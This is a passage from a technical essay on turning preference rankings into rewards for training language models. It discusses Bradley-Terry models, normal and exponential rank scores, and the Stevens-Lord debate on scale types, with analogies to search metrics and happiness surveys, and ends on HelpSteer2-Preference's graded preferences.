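As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and use the classifier's log odds as the reward. If opponents are a random sample of responses, the classifier estimates each response's average chance of winning, which is the Borda count again.

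*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the paper, compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. The classifiers generally did better, and their lead grew with the noise, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

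These experiments tested reward models with best-of-500 sampling, in which the language model writes 500 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiments support order consistency for picking the best response but don't test other uses. Sun and colleagues' claim that an increasing transformation of the reward won't affect the results of optimisation is true of best-of-500, but not of maximising average reward under a KL penalty, where the spacing between scores also matters.

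The spacing between rewards also affects how quickly training works. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies policy gradient methods, the standard algorithms for training a policy on rewards, which make slow progress when the policy's usual responses all get similar rewards. Suppose a policy almost always gives one of two mediocre responses, equally often, and hardly ever gives a third, excellent one. Rewards of 1 for the excellent response and 0.01 and 0 for the mediocre ones put all three in the right order, and so do rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. But the variance of the rewards the policy receives is roughly 8,000 times larger in the second case, so the policy can learn much faster.

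Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, they also prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly can train the policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that gets almost every pair wrong trains it faster. Their experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters support these results. In some, a stand-in reward model with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did. They normalised the rewards first, so a difference in units cannot explain the result. The theory also implies that a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may barely separate another's, in which case reward spacing that suits the first policy will train the second slowly.

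## Normal scores: strength supplied by an assumed distribution

Thurstone's method needs many judgments of the same items, but a developer often has just one ranking of the responses to a prompt. For a single ranking, Thurstone suggested assuming that the items' values are normally distributed. The ranking can't contradict this assumption, because any ranking is compatible with any distribution of values. The normal curve in his law instead describes one judge's impressions of one item, and repeated judgments can contradict it.

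The resulting gaps are what one would expect on average if the assumption were true. They don't measure any of the three kinds of strength, because the calculation doesn't use anyone's consistency, agreement with others or stake in the outcome.

### Galton's prize problem

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide its prize money between first and second place. His rule gives each winner a share in proportion to their lead over third place, the best competitor who wins nothing. Karl Pearson explains in *Life of Francis Galton* that finding the answer requires the average gaps between first, second and third.

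The organisers know only the finishing order, so Galton assumed that ability follows a normal distribution. For 100 competitors, he divided the area under the normal curve into 100 equal parts and placed each competitor at the point that halves their part. This puts the top three at 2.576, 2.170 and 1.960 standard deviations above the mean. The winner leads third place by 0.616 and the runner-up by 0.210, so the winner gets 74.6% of the money and the runner-up 25.4%, or roughly three to one.

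Galton's placing was an approximation. Pearson gives the exact average gaps as 0.360 and 0.202, which lower the winner's share to 73.6%. The share is 71.9% with 10 competitors and 74.1% with 1,000, so it depends little on the number of competitors. Pearson had heard that at least one public school divided its prizes three to one, for reasons nobody seemed to know.

The shape of the curve matters more. If ability had a uniform distribution, the average gaps would all be equal and the fair split would be two to one. An exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, gives exactly three to one for any field of three or more. A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail, and if doubling the level of ability cuts the number of people above it to a quarter, the split in a large field is five to one. The finishing order is the same in every case, so the organisers cannot use it to choose between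 the curves.

The three-to-one ratio is also only an average. Galton noticed that the winner's fair share in any particular competition, calculated from the actual marks, could fall almost anywhere between 50% and 100%, with all values about equally likely. An organiser who always pays three to one will therefore often be far off in a single competition, though about right over many.

Pearson was more interested in the general pattern that people in a normal population crowd in the middle and thin out at the ends. Among 100 people, the average gap between the 50th and 51st is about 0.025 standard deviations, a fourteenth of the gap between first and second. Pearson thought this explained why the top few candidates in a competitive examination are often further apart in marks than candidates halfway down the list.

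### From prizes to scores

In 1938 the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates published tables that extend Galton's idea to every place in a ranking. After judges ranked some items, an experimenter could look up a number for each place and analyse the numbers like ordinary measurements. Each number is the average value of the item in that place when the items are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

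The average follows from counting. Suppose one of $n$ draws lands at $x$. To finish in place $i$, it needs $i-1$ of the other draws to land above it, each with probability $1-\Phi(x)$, and the remaining $n-i$ to land below it, each with probability $\Phi(x)$. There are $n!/\big((i-1)!\,(n-i)!\big)$ ways to choose which draw lands at $x$ and which ones land above it. Weighting each $x$ by the normal density $\varphi(x)$ and adding up gives

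$$m_i=\frac{n!}{(i-1)!\,(n-i)!}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\big[1-\Phi(x)\big]^{i-1}\,\Phi(x)^{n-i}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

The normal score for the best of five items is $5\int x\,\Phi(x)^4\varphi(x)\,dx$, or 1.163. With two items, the scores are 0.564 and −0.564, so every pair gets the same gap of 1.13.

The integral was laborious before computers, and several shortcuts replace it with a single formula:

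$$s_i=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n+1-i-c}{n+1-2c}\right)$$

Setting $c=\tfrac12$ gives Galton's rule. The mathematician Bartel van der Waerden used $c=0$ in the 1950s, and the Swedish statistician Gunnar Blom proposed $c=\tfrac38$, which comes closest to the exact averages. For the best of five, Blom's version gives 1.180, van der Waerden's 0.967 and Galton's 1.282. Van der Waerden's score is lower because it takes the average percentile of the best of five draws, the 83rd, and converts that to a position, instead of averaging the positions themselves. Percentiles are further apart towards the end of the normal curve, so an occasional draw at the 99th percentile raises the average position by more than it raises the average percentile.

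The same method works for other distributions. Exponential scores, also called Savage scores after the statistician I. Richard Savage, assume that quality has a long upper tail. An exponential distribution has no memory: among items above any given level, the amounts by which they exceed it have the same exponential distribution again. The smallest of $i$ such amounts averages $1/i$, so the gap between place $i$ and the next place down is $1/i$, and the score is the sum

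$$s_i=\frac1i+\frac1{i+1}+\dots+\frac1n$$

### Five items under four rules

| Place | Equal steps | Expected normal scores | Van der Waerden scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1.163 | 0.967 | 2.283 |
| Second | 4 | 0.495 | 0.431 | 1.283 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.783 |
| Fourth | 2 | −0.495 | −0.431 | 0.450 |
| Fifth | 1 | −1.163 | −0.967 | 0.200 |
| Gap between first and second | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
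| Gap between second and third | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of the two gaps | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

Only ratios are comparable between columns, since each rule has its own unit. The rules differ even more at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. Both sets of normal scores are symmetrical, so the gap between fourth and fifth equals the gap between first and second. Under exponential scores, the gap between fourth and fifth is only a quarter of the gap between first and second. Someone who expected most responses to be good and a few to be terrible could reverse the exponential distribution, which would make the bottom gap four times the top one.

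These differences can change which policy looks better. A policy that always gives the second-ranked response scores 4 under equal steps, while one that tosses a coin between the first and the fourth averages 3.5. The coin-tossing policy also loses under both kinds of normal score, but it wins under exponential scores, by 1.37 to 1.28.

Spacing ranks in equal steps also assumes a distribution of quality, namely a uniform one. The practice is common. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a language model judge ranks a group of responses, and a formula converts the ranks to rewards in equal steps from 1 down to −1. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also get equal steps. They replace each reward with the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher, which makes the starting model's rewards uniform. They do this because the formula for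 the best policy under a KL penalty contains a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and estimating it from samples is infeasible when rewards have a long upper tail. By their calculation, normally distributed rewards and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would require about $10^{40}$ samples. With uniform rewards the constant is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$.

Matrenok and colleagues warn that assuming a particular distribution for the original rewards could introduce significant errors. Percentiles avoid that assumption, but they space ranks evenly. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th counts as much as moving from the 89th to the 99th, even if the second improvement is ten times as large in the original rewards.

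### What Chernoff and Savage proved

The best-known argument for normal scores comes from statistical testing. Suppose a researcher measures some quantity in two groups and wants to know whether one group's values are shifted upwards. The standard method, the t-test, compares the two averages. A rank test ranks the measurements from both groups together, replaces each with a score based on its rank, and compares the groups' total scores.

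Using ranks instead of the measurements themselves can make a test less efficient, meaning that it needs more observations for the same chance of detecting a small shift in a large sample. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, showed that the rank test with equal steps, known as the Wilcoxon test, is always at least 0.864 times as efficient as the t-test, so it needs at most about 16% more data. Chernoff and Savage (1958), in *Asymptotic Normality and Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Test Statistics*, proved that with normal scores the rank test is at least as efficient as the t-test. *On Hodges and Lehmann’s “6/π Result”* (2013) notes that, under mild conditions, the two are equally efficient only when the data are normal.

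Despite this theorem, normal scores don't recover what the ranking lost. When the data are strongly skewed, normal scores are poor estimates of where the measurements lie, because they put the lowest as far from the middle as the highest. Yet by the theorem, the test that uses them still beats the t-test, so its efficiency can't depend on getting the spacing right.

Suppose one model wrote the responses ranked first and second, and another wrote the other three. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five places go to the first model, and first and second give the highest total under all four rules in the table, so each rule gives the same one-sided p-value, 1 in 10. Now replace every underlying quality $q$ with $e^{q}$. The gaps in quality at the top grow relative to those at the bottom, but the order stays the same, so the scores, totals and p-value don't change. A shift test can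 therefore show that one group tends to rank above the other, but not how strong the preference is, because strength depends on the relative sizes of the gaps.

Normal scores aren't always the best choice, even for testing. For some distributions, the equal-step test is up to 6/π (about 1.91) times as efficient.

### When the scores ignore a disaster

Suppose a developer has five responses to each of two prompts. The first prompt asks for a summary of an email, and the five summaries differ by a word or two. An ideal judge would give them 81, 80.5, 80, 79.5 and 79 out of 100. The second prompt asks how much of a medicine a child can take. Four answers are sound and the fifth recommends a lethal dose, so the judge would give them 90, 88, 87, 85 and 2.

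Both prompts get the same normal scores from a ranking, from 1.163 to −1.163. On the medicine prompt, the gap between the fourth and fifth answers is 94% of the distance from best to worst, but normal scores make it 29%. The fourth answer also gets a score of −0.495, so training would discourage a response almost as good as the best one. On the email prompt, normal scores turn differences that hardly anyone would notice into a large spread.

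Even if quality were normally distributed on every prompt, the scores would be averages that fit few individual prompts well. For example, the gap between the best and second-best of five normal draws averages 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.56. *Quantile-Scaled Bayesian Optimization Using Rank-Only Feedback* (2025), which uses ranks to search for the best setting of a system, allows for this kind of error by converting each rank to a normal score and treating that score as a noisy observation, with noise that depends on the rank. The noise term accounts for random variation around the assumed distribution, but not for the possibility that the distribution is wrong.

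Some methods use ranks in order to ignore magnitudes. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts normal scores into GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, a signed weight that sets how far training raises or lowers the probability of a response. In a group of eight, one extreme reward can get an advantage as large as 2.65. The paper uses Galton's rule instead, which limits the advantage to 1.53.

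That limit contains the damage when a faulty scorer produced the extreme reward, but it hides how bad the response is when the response really is a disaster. If the rewards matched the ideal marks for the medicine prompt, ordinary GRPO would give the lethal answer an advantage of −2.0 and all four sound answers positive advantages. Chen and colleagues give tied rewards equal scores and set all advantages to zero when every reward in the group is the same, but the full spread returns if all the rewards differ even slightly.

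They tested the method on a model that answers questions about images, with rewards from an automatic check of the answers and no human preferences. The full method also included a new way of dividing credit among the words of a response. It beat all the alternatives on three benchmarks, where replacing normal scores with ordinary standardisation lowered scores by between 4.4 and 6.1 percentage points. On the other two benchmarks, the model did worse than it had before this training, scoring 45.6% against 54.1% on one of them. They didn't test ordinary standardisation on those two, so it's unclear whether normal scores contributed to the losses. Normal scores alone improved on published GRPO results by 0.2, 1.4 and 3.9 points on the first three benchmarks.

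*HumorGen* (2026), on training language models to write jokes, initially favoured the opposite choice, keeping standardised Elo ratings because the differences between them carry information about intensity of preference that ranks discard. It also tried equally spaced values from 1 to −1, which removed a strong skew in the advantages and balanced the numbers of rewarded and penalised jokes. The skew might have reflected intensity of preference, or it might have been an artefact of the rating system. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, so the gaps between them also depend on an assumed link function.

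### Responses selected for quality

Developers rarely rank a random sample of a model's responses. They often discard poor ones first, so the remaining responses are not normally distributed even if the original ones were. Suppose a model writes 50 responses with normally distributed quality and a filter keeps the best five. On average, these five lie 2.25, 1.85, 1.63, 1.46 and 1.33 standard deviations above the mean of the original distribution. The gap between first and second is about three times the gap between fourth and fifth, whereas normal scores for five items make the two gaps equal. Exponential scores fit better here because these five responses come from the upper tail of the normal distribution.

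Galton noticed this problem in competitions. Many people don't enter because they know they would lose, so he recommended calculating the prizes for a field much larger than the number of entrants. Pearson adds that the first two horses in the Derby are the best of all the horses that might have run, not only of those that did. The correction works if one knows roughly how many candidates dropped out and how, but a developer who buys ranked responses may know neither.

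Normal scores cause a different distortion when most items reach the top of the rating scale. SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, has 16 summaries of each article. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 86.7% of its ratings for factual consistency are 5 out of 5. At that rate, about 14 of an article's 16 summaries share the top rating. If a judge had to rank all 16, normal scores would spread those 14 from 1.77 down to −0.99.

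### Matching the distribution of human ratings

Instead of assuming a normal curve, a developer can take the distribution from human ratings. The technique, called quantile matching, gives an item at a certain percentile of the ranking the score at the same percentile of the chosen distribution:

$$\text{score}=F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{rank}}(\text{item})\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of items ranked at or below this one, and $F_{\text{human}}^{-1}$ gives the human rating at that percentile. If the human distribution were normal, this would be the normal-scores method.

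Liu and colleagues' system, PairS, has a language model compare texts two at a time and sorts them into a ranking. To convert the ranking into scores from 1 to 5, they suggest either assuming a distribution, with the normal curve as "a simple and suitable guess", or estimating one from rated examples. If 10% of human ratings are 1 and 20% are 2, the lowest 10% of the ranking gets a 1 and the next 20% gets a 2. Their experiments don't test the resulting spacing between scores, because they measure success by rank correlation, which depends only on order.

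Another of their experiments shows that matching the human distribution of scores does not always make ratings more accurate, since the right proportion of 5s can still go to the wrong texts. They adjusted a language model's ratings to correct its bias toward certain scores, using the human distribution as the target. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a collection of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval.

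Quantile matching with rated examples has since become a common step in automated grading. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) uses it to correct judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to put models' judgments of facial emotion on the experts' scale of 0 to 7. It also warns that a mapping fitted to the test images has already used the experts' answers, so a high score might come from the mapping and not the model.

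*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports the most extensive test, a comparison of 17 ways of correcting language-model judges on five datasets of human ratings. Its version of quantile matching starts from the judge's ratings rather than a ranking. If a judge rates half of all responses 3 or lower and people rate half of them 2 or lower, the judge's 3 becomes a 2. The method cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and ranked first overall. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the improvement came from correcting the scale, not from better judgments of which response was better.

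The methods that learn as ratings arrive don't need many of them. After 200 examples, their error was typically only 5% or 6% above the lowest it ever reached. The task mattered more than the method. None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own marking criteria, so a 4 on one question doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 on another.

Subasic and colleagues fit one mapping to a judge's ratings across many prompts, so this approach also avoids giving every prompt the same spread. Five nearly identical summaries for one prompt can all get a 4, while for another prompt a lethal answer can get a 1 and the other four answers 5s. This requires the judge to rate every response on a common scale. If the judge only ranked the responses to each prompt, matching each ranking to the human distribution would again give both prompts the same five scores.

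Human ratings supply the distribution, but the distances between grades still come from the numbers on the scale. A one-point error counts the same between 1 and 2 as between 4 and 5, although the raters may have thought the first difference far more serious. Averaging the grades also assumes that they are equally spaced, an assumption psychologists were already disputing in the 1940s.

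## Stevens and Lord: whether scores made from ranks may be averaged

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure a sensation. Its 19 members, from the physical sciences and psychology, argued for seven years without agreeing. Their final report focused on a scale of loudness that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. One member said that any quantitative law of sensation was meaningless unless someone could explain what it meant to add two sensations.

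Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind determines which calculations make sense. He classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Example | Changes that preserve it | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one swap of numbers | Counts, most common category |
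| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any increasing transformation | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Standard deviation divided by mean |

Each scale also allows the statistics in the rows above it. On an interval scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but ratios of differences don't depend on them. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, and it remains so when both are converted to Fahrenheit.

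Stevens accepted a statistic for a scale only if it remained valid under every transformation listed for that scale in the third column. The item with the median score is still the median after any increasing transformation, but an item at the mean usually doesn't stay there. So, strictly, one should not average ordinal data. He even thought the usual rank correlation required an interval scale, because it treats successive ranks as equally spaced.

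Stevens didn't want to outlaw averaging ordinal scores, though. Most scales that psychologists used were ordinal, and he conceded that averaging them often led to fruitful results. He wrote that the mean is wrong to the extent that the intervals on the scale are unequal.

### Two systems and three prompts

Suppose a judge ranks five systems' responses to each of three prompts, giving 5 to the best and 1 to the worst. System P gets 5, 5 and 1, and system Q gets 4, 4 and 4. The table shows their averages under three of the scoring rules from the previous section, each of which assumes a different distribution of quality.

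| Scoring rule | Average for P | Average for Q | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 3.67 | 4.00 | Q |
| Expected normal scores | 0.388 | 0.495 | Q |
| Exponential scores | 1.589 | 1.283 | P |

All three rules are increasing transformations of the same ranks, so the ranks give no reason to prefer one of them. Whether P or Q has the higher average depends on how much second place is worth. If last place is worth 0 and first place 1, P averages 2/3 under any rule, and Q averages the value of second place, which is 0.75 under equal steps, 0.71 under normal scores and 0.52 under exponential scores.

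Stevens's alternative is to compare medians. P has the better median under every rule, because its median is first place and its competitor's is second. But P's median would be the same whether its third response was the second best or recommended a lethal dose of medicine.

For some pairs of systems the choice of rule doesn't matter. Let $f(k)$ be the score a rule gives to grade $k$, and let $S_P(k)$ be the share of P's grades that are higher than $k$. The difference between the two averages is then

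$$\bar f_P-\bar f_Q=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big[f(k+1)-f(k)\big]\,\big[S_P(k)-S_Q(k)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gap between neighbouring grades, which an increasing transformation can make any positive size. If the second bracket is never negative and is positive at least once, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance, P has the higher average under every rule. If the second bracket is positive for some gaps and negative for others, either system can be put ahead by sufficiently widening a gap that favours it. For P and Q, the second bracket is −1/3 for the three lower gaps and +2/3 for the top one, so P has the higher average whenever the top gap is more than a third of the whole range.

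When both systems answer the same number of prompts, one can check for dominance by sorting each system's grades and comparing best with best, second best with second best, and so on. Suppose system R gets 2, 5 and 4, and system S gets 3, 1 and 5 on the same prompts. S beats R on two of the three prompts, but the sorted grades are 5, 4, 2 for R and 5, 3, 1 for S, so R has the higher average under every rule.

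This guarantee requires using the same rule for every prompt. If the gap between grades 2 and 3 on the first prompt separated a lethal dose from a safe one, S could easily have the higher average. When the spacing can differ between prompts, a system is certain to have the higher average only if it ranks at least as high as the other on every prompt and higher on at least one.

### Lord's football numbers

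The best-known criticism of Stevens's rule is a two-page story by Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The first-year students complain that theirs are too low, and the professor has secretly heard that someone tampered with the machine. He believes one can't average shirt numbers because they are only labels, but he consults a statistician, who averages them anyway.

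The machine's original stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, and the students' 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. The mean of 1,600 random draws has a standard deviation of 16.0/40 = 0.4, so the students' mean is 10 standard deviations below the stock's. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of a mean that far from 54.3 is below 1 in 100. When the professor objects, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws over a billion samples of his own, and only two have means that far from 54.3.

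The statistician's calculation is correct, and it would be equally correct for P and Q. Suppose there were 3,000 prompts, with P first on two-thirds of them and last on the rest, and Q always second. With equal steps between ranks, Q leads by about 10 standard errors. With exponential scores, P leads by 17. Both tests are valid and neither result is due to chance. The leader changes because someone chose different scores for the same ranks.

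*A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) explains why the story seems to refute Stevens. The shirt numbers are only labels for the players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. Mixing equal amounts of stock from two machines gives a mean exactly halfway between theirs, so differences in the machines' bias can be compared, and the mean measures bias on an interval scale. The test therefore obeys Stevens's rule. The paper adds that in a 1954 clarification, which only three papers had cited by 2009, Lord accepted that a conclusion about an ordinal property shouldn't depend on the choice of scale.

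Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that data don't have a fixed scale type. In their example, guests at a reception received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, using it as a label. She then looked around and doubted that 126 people had come, using it as a count. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend doing the analysis first, then asking what kind of scale the conclusion requires and whether the data plausibly provide it. They also cite the statistician John Tukey's warning that treating slightly miscalibrated measurements as only ordinal throws away much of their information.

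Their advice suits reward models, because picking the best response requires only the right order, while training under a KL penalty also requires the right gaps. For P and Q, "Q is better on average" holds only if the value of second place is more than two-thirds of the way from last to first, and a developer can ask whether there is any reason to believe that. Lord's argument doesn't provide one, since it covers only whether chance could explain the difference.

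### Search results and professors' salaries

A similar dispute began in information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers average scores over many queries. One common score, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. The score is 1 if that result comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.33 if third.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, argue that most such scores are not interval scales, so researchers shouldn't average them. They propose listing every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results, sorting the patterns by score and replacing each score with its place in that list, which makes the steps between scores equal. In their experiments, this changed on average about 25% of the decisions about which search engines differed significantly.

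Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that unequal steps are fine if something outside the data fixes them. He imagines a university with four grades of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal and the pay differences between them are unequal, but the average salary is still meaningful. Likewise, if users would pay 1 cent for a results page whose first relevant result is at the top, half a cent if it is second and a third of a cent if it is third, the average reciprocal rank is the average revenue per search in cents. Equal steps would make a drop from 1st to 2nd place as bad as a drop from 99th to 100th, which Moffat doubts any user would accept.

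Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) defend their position in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*. In the theory of measurement they use, an interval scale requires equally spaced objects in the world, so that smaller differences can be marked off inside larger ones. They conclude that the salary example is not an interval scale and that one can't take its mean. They also distinguish the everyday sense of "meaningful" from the technical one, in which a statement is meaningful if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. In their example, which uses five temperatures each for Paris and Rome, Rome has the higher mean in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius and the lower one in Fahrenheit, so only the comparison of ordinary means is meaningful.

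Giner (2023), in *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures*, attributes the disagreement to the two sides' different theories of measurement. On salaries, Moffat seems right. The requirement for equal spacing would matter if the professors' grades had to define the dollar scale, but that scale exists without them. Multiplying the average salary by the number of professors gives the university's wage bill.

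His case for reciprocal rank is weaker because he invented the market research that sets the prices. Without real evidence of that kind, reciprocal rank is one of infinitely many ways to space the same order, and equal steps are another. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure isn't meant to make a score a more defensible measure of usefulness.

The same applies to rewards made from ranks. Replacing ranks with equally spaced scores produces an interval scale of places, on which moving up two places is twice moving up one. But moving up two places doesn't necessarily mean the response is better by twice as much. To average strength of preference, a developer needs an outside reason for the size of each step, as the university had.

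### Happiness surveys

Economists have argued over the same problem in surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, which governments use to set policy. Respondents might say they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers compare the average answers of different groups.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that survey answers on an ordered scale can almost never show which group is happier on average. Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the second. If we replace each person's happiness $h$ with $e^h$, people stay in the same order, so their survey answers would not change. But the mean of $e^h$ is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h$, which gives 1.82 for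 the first group and 2.05 for the second. The second group now has the higher average because the transformation stretches the top of the scale, where it has more members.

Neither group dominates the other here, because two normal distributions with different spreads always cross. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research. In each, they concluded that the conditions for ranking the averages without further assumptions did not hold, and they reversed the standard results with transformations they considered plausible. For example, whether men had become happier relative to women depended on the assumed distribution.

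Caspar Kaiser, an economist at Warwick Business School, and his co-authors have replied by asking how distorted a scale must be before a result reverses. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) measures distortion as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring grades, divided by its largest possible value. This measure is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when one gap covers the whole range.

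To find out how people space the grades, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then drag sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average distortion was 0.17 after corrections, and about 36% said they had wanted exactly equal spacing. Because the slider task is demanding, the researchers also had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their actual heights, which gave a distortion of 0.14.

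They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some increasing transformation, but only about 25% could do so within the range of distortion typical of the slider experiment, 0.15 to 0.20. Of the estimates that were significant at the 5% level and that the papers' conclusions relied on, hardly any changed sign within that range. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. For instance, the amount of income that would make up for being unemployed varied substantially even under mild distortions.

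This convincingly answers the claim that happiness data show nothing, but it gives weaker support to policy training. Finding which of two policies has the higher average reward is like finding the sign of an effect, which often stays the same when the scores are unevenly spaced. Training under a KL penalty uses the ratios of the gaps between rewards, which is closer to comparing the sizes of the effects of unemployment and income on happiness.

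A small distortion of the scale can reverse even the order of two averages. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, a distortion of just over 0.11 is enough to put P ahead of Q. This happens when the gap between the top two grades is slightly more than a third of the range and the other three gaps are equal. More prompts wouldn't help, because the distortion needed depends only on how often each system gets each grade. With the same proportions over 3,000 prompts, Q's lead under equal gaps would be overwhelmingly significant but just as easy to reverse. A developer comparing averages can calculate the distortion needed to reverse them, which is more informative than a significance test alone.

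### Evidence for an interval scale

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, rewards fitted to repeated comparisons, unlike ranks, form an interval scale of how consistently people choose. The data determine the ratios of the gaps between rewards, so one can't transform the rewards freely. Squaring them, for example, would make the model predict the wrong choice rates. Checking that the gaps add up, as Thurstone did, provides some evidence for an interval scale.

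But as with the football numbers, an interval scale of one property need not be an interval scale of another. The rewards might measure the log odds of a choice very well even if a gap of 2 matters ten times as much as a gap of 1, or half as much. Averaging the rewards would still give the correct average log odds. To conclude how much people benefit on average, we would also need evidence that benefit rises linearly with log odds, and comparisons alone don't provide it.

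Averaging over prompts also requires a common unit. Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the loss. These constants cancel when two policies answer the same prompts, but using a different unit for each prompt can change which policy comes out ahead. Under exponential scores, P leads Q by 1.00 on each of the first two prompts and trails by 1.08 on the third. If a given difference in score is twice as important on the third prompt, Q comes out ahead.

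The best evidence would relate rewards to some outside quantity, as salaries relate professors' grades to dollars. For a coding assistant, this might be the minutes a programmer spends fixing each response. If the reward rises by the same amount for every ten minutes saved, on every kind of task, then the average reward measures the average time saved, only in a different unit. The average reward could still be a poor measure of frustration, which might rise much faster in the third hour of fixing than in the first.

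Behaviour can provide similar evidence. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2022 finding by Kaiser and the economist Andrew Oswald that people's chance of later quitting changes almost linearly with how satisfied they say they are with their jobs, housing and health. They also cite Liu and Netzer (2023), who use response times, since people tend to answer faster when their true position is far from the boundary between two grades. Both methods still rely on an assumption about how behaviour relates to feeling. For example, a linear relationship between satisfaction scores and quitting shows that equal steps in the scores are equal steps in happiness only if the chance of quitting itself changes linearly with happiness.

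Choices between gambles would more directly test how policy training uses rewards. For instance, an annotator should be indifferent between a response with a reward of 2 and a coin toss between responses with rewards of 3 and 1. Annotators could also judge which of two differences is larger, or state how much better one response is. These statements are the easiest to collect, but "slightly better" and "much better" are ordered grades too, and someone still has to decide how far apart they are.

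## HelpSteer2-Preference: annotators state how much better

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA had annotators state how much better one response was than another, and tests several ways of training reward models on it. Strength of preference here means the degree an annotator states. Under NVIDIA's instructions, that degree depends mainly on how serious the worse response's faults are, so it is closer to importance than to consistency or agreement.

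### Six grades and no tie

Each annotator read a prompt and two responses, and rated both responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a short justification. The scale has no 0 because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to pick a side and look harder for small differences. Annotators could still mark both responses as too bad to compare.

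"Slightly better" covers matters of taste and minor differences in clarity or layout. If two responses tie in every other way, the annotator should call the shorter one slightly better. "Better" covers clear differences where the worse response is still appropriate. "Much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other isn't, or when only one follows the instructions. This is the top of the scale, so a correct answer would be rated better by 3 whether the other response gave a lethal dose of medicine or the wrong date for a battle.

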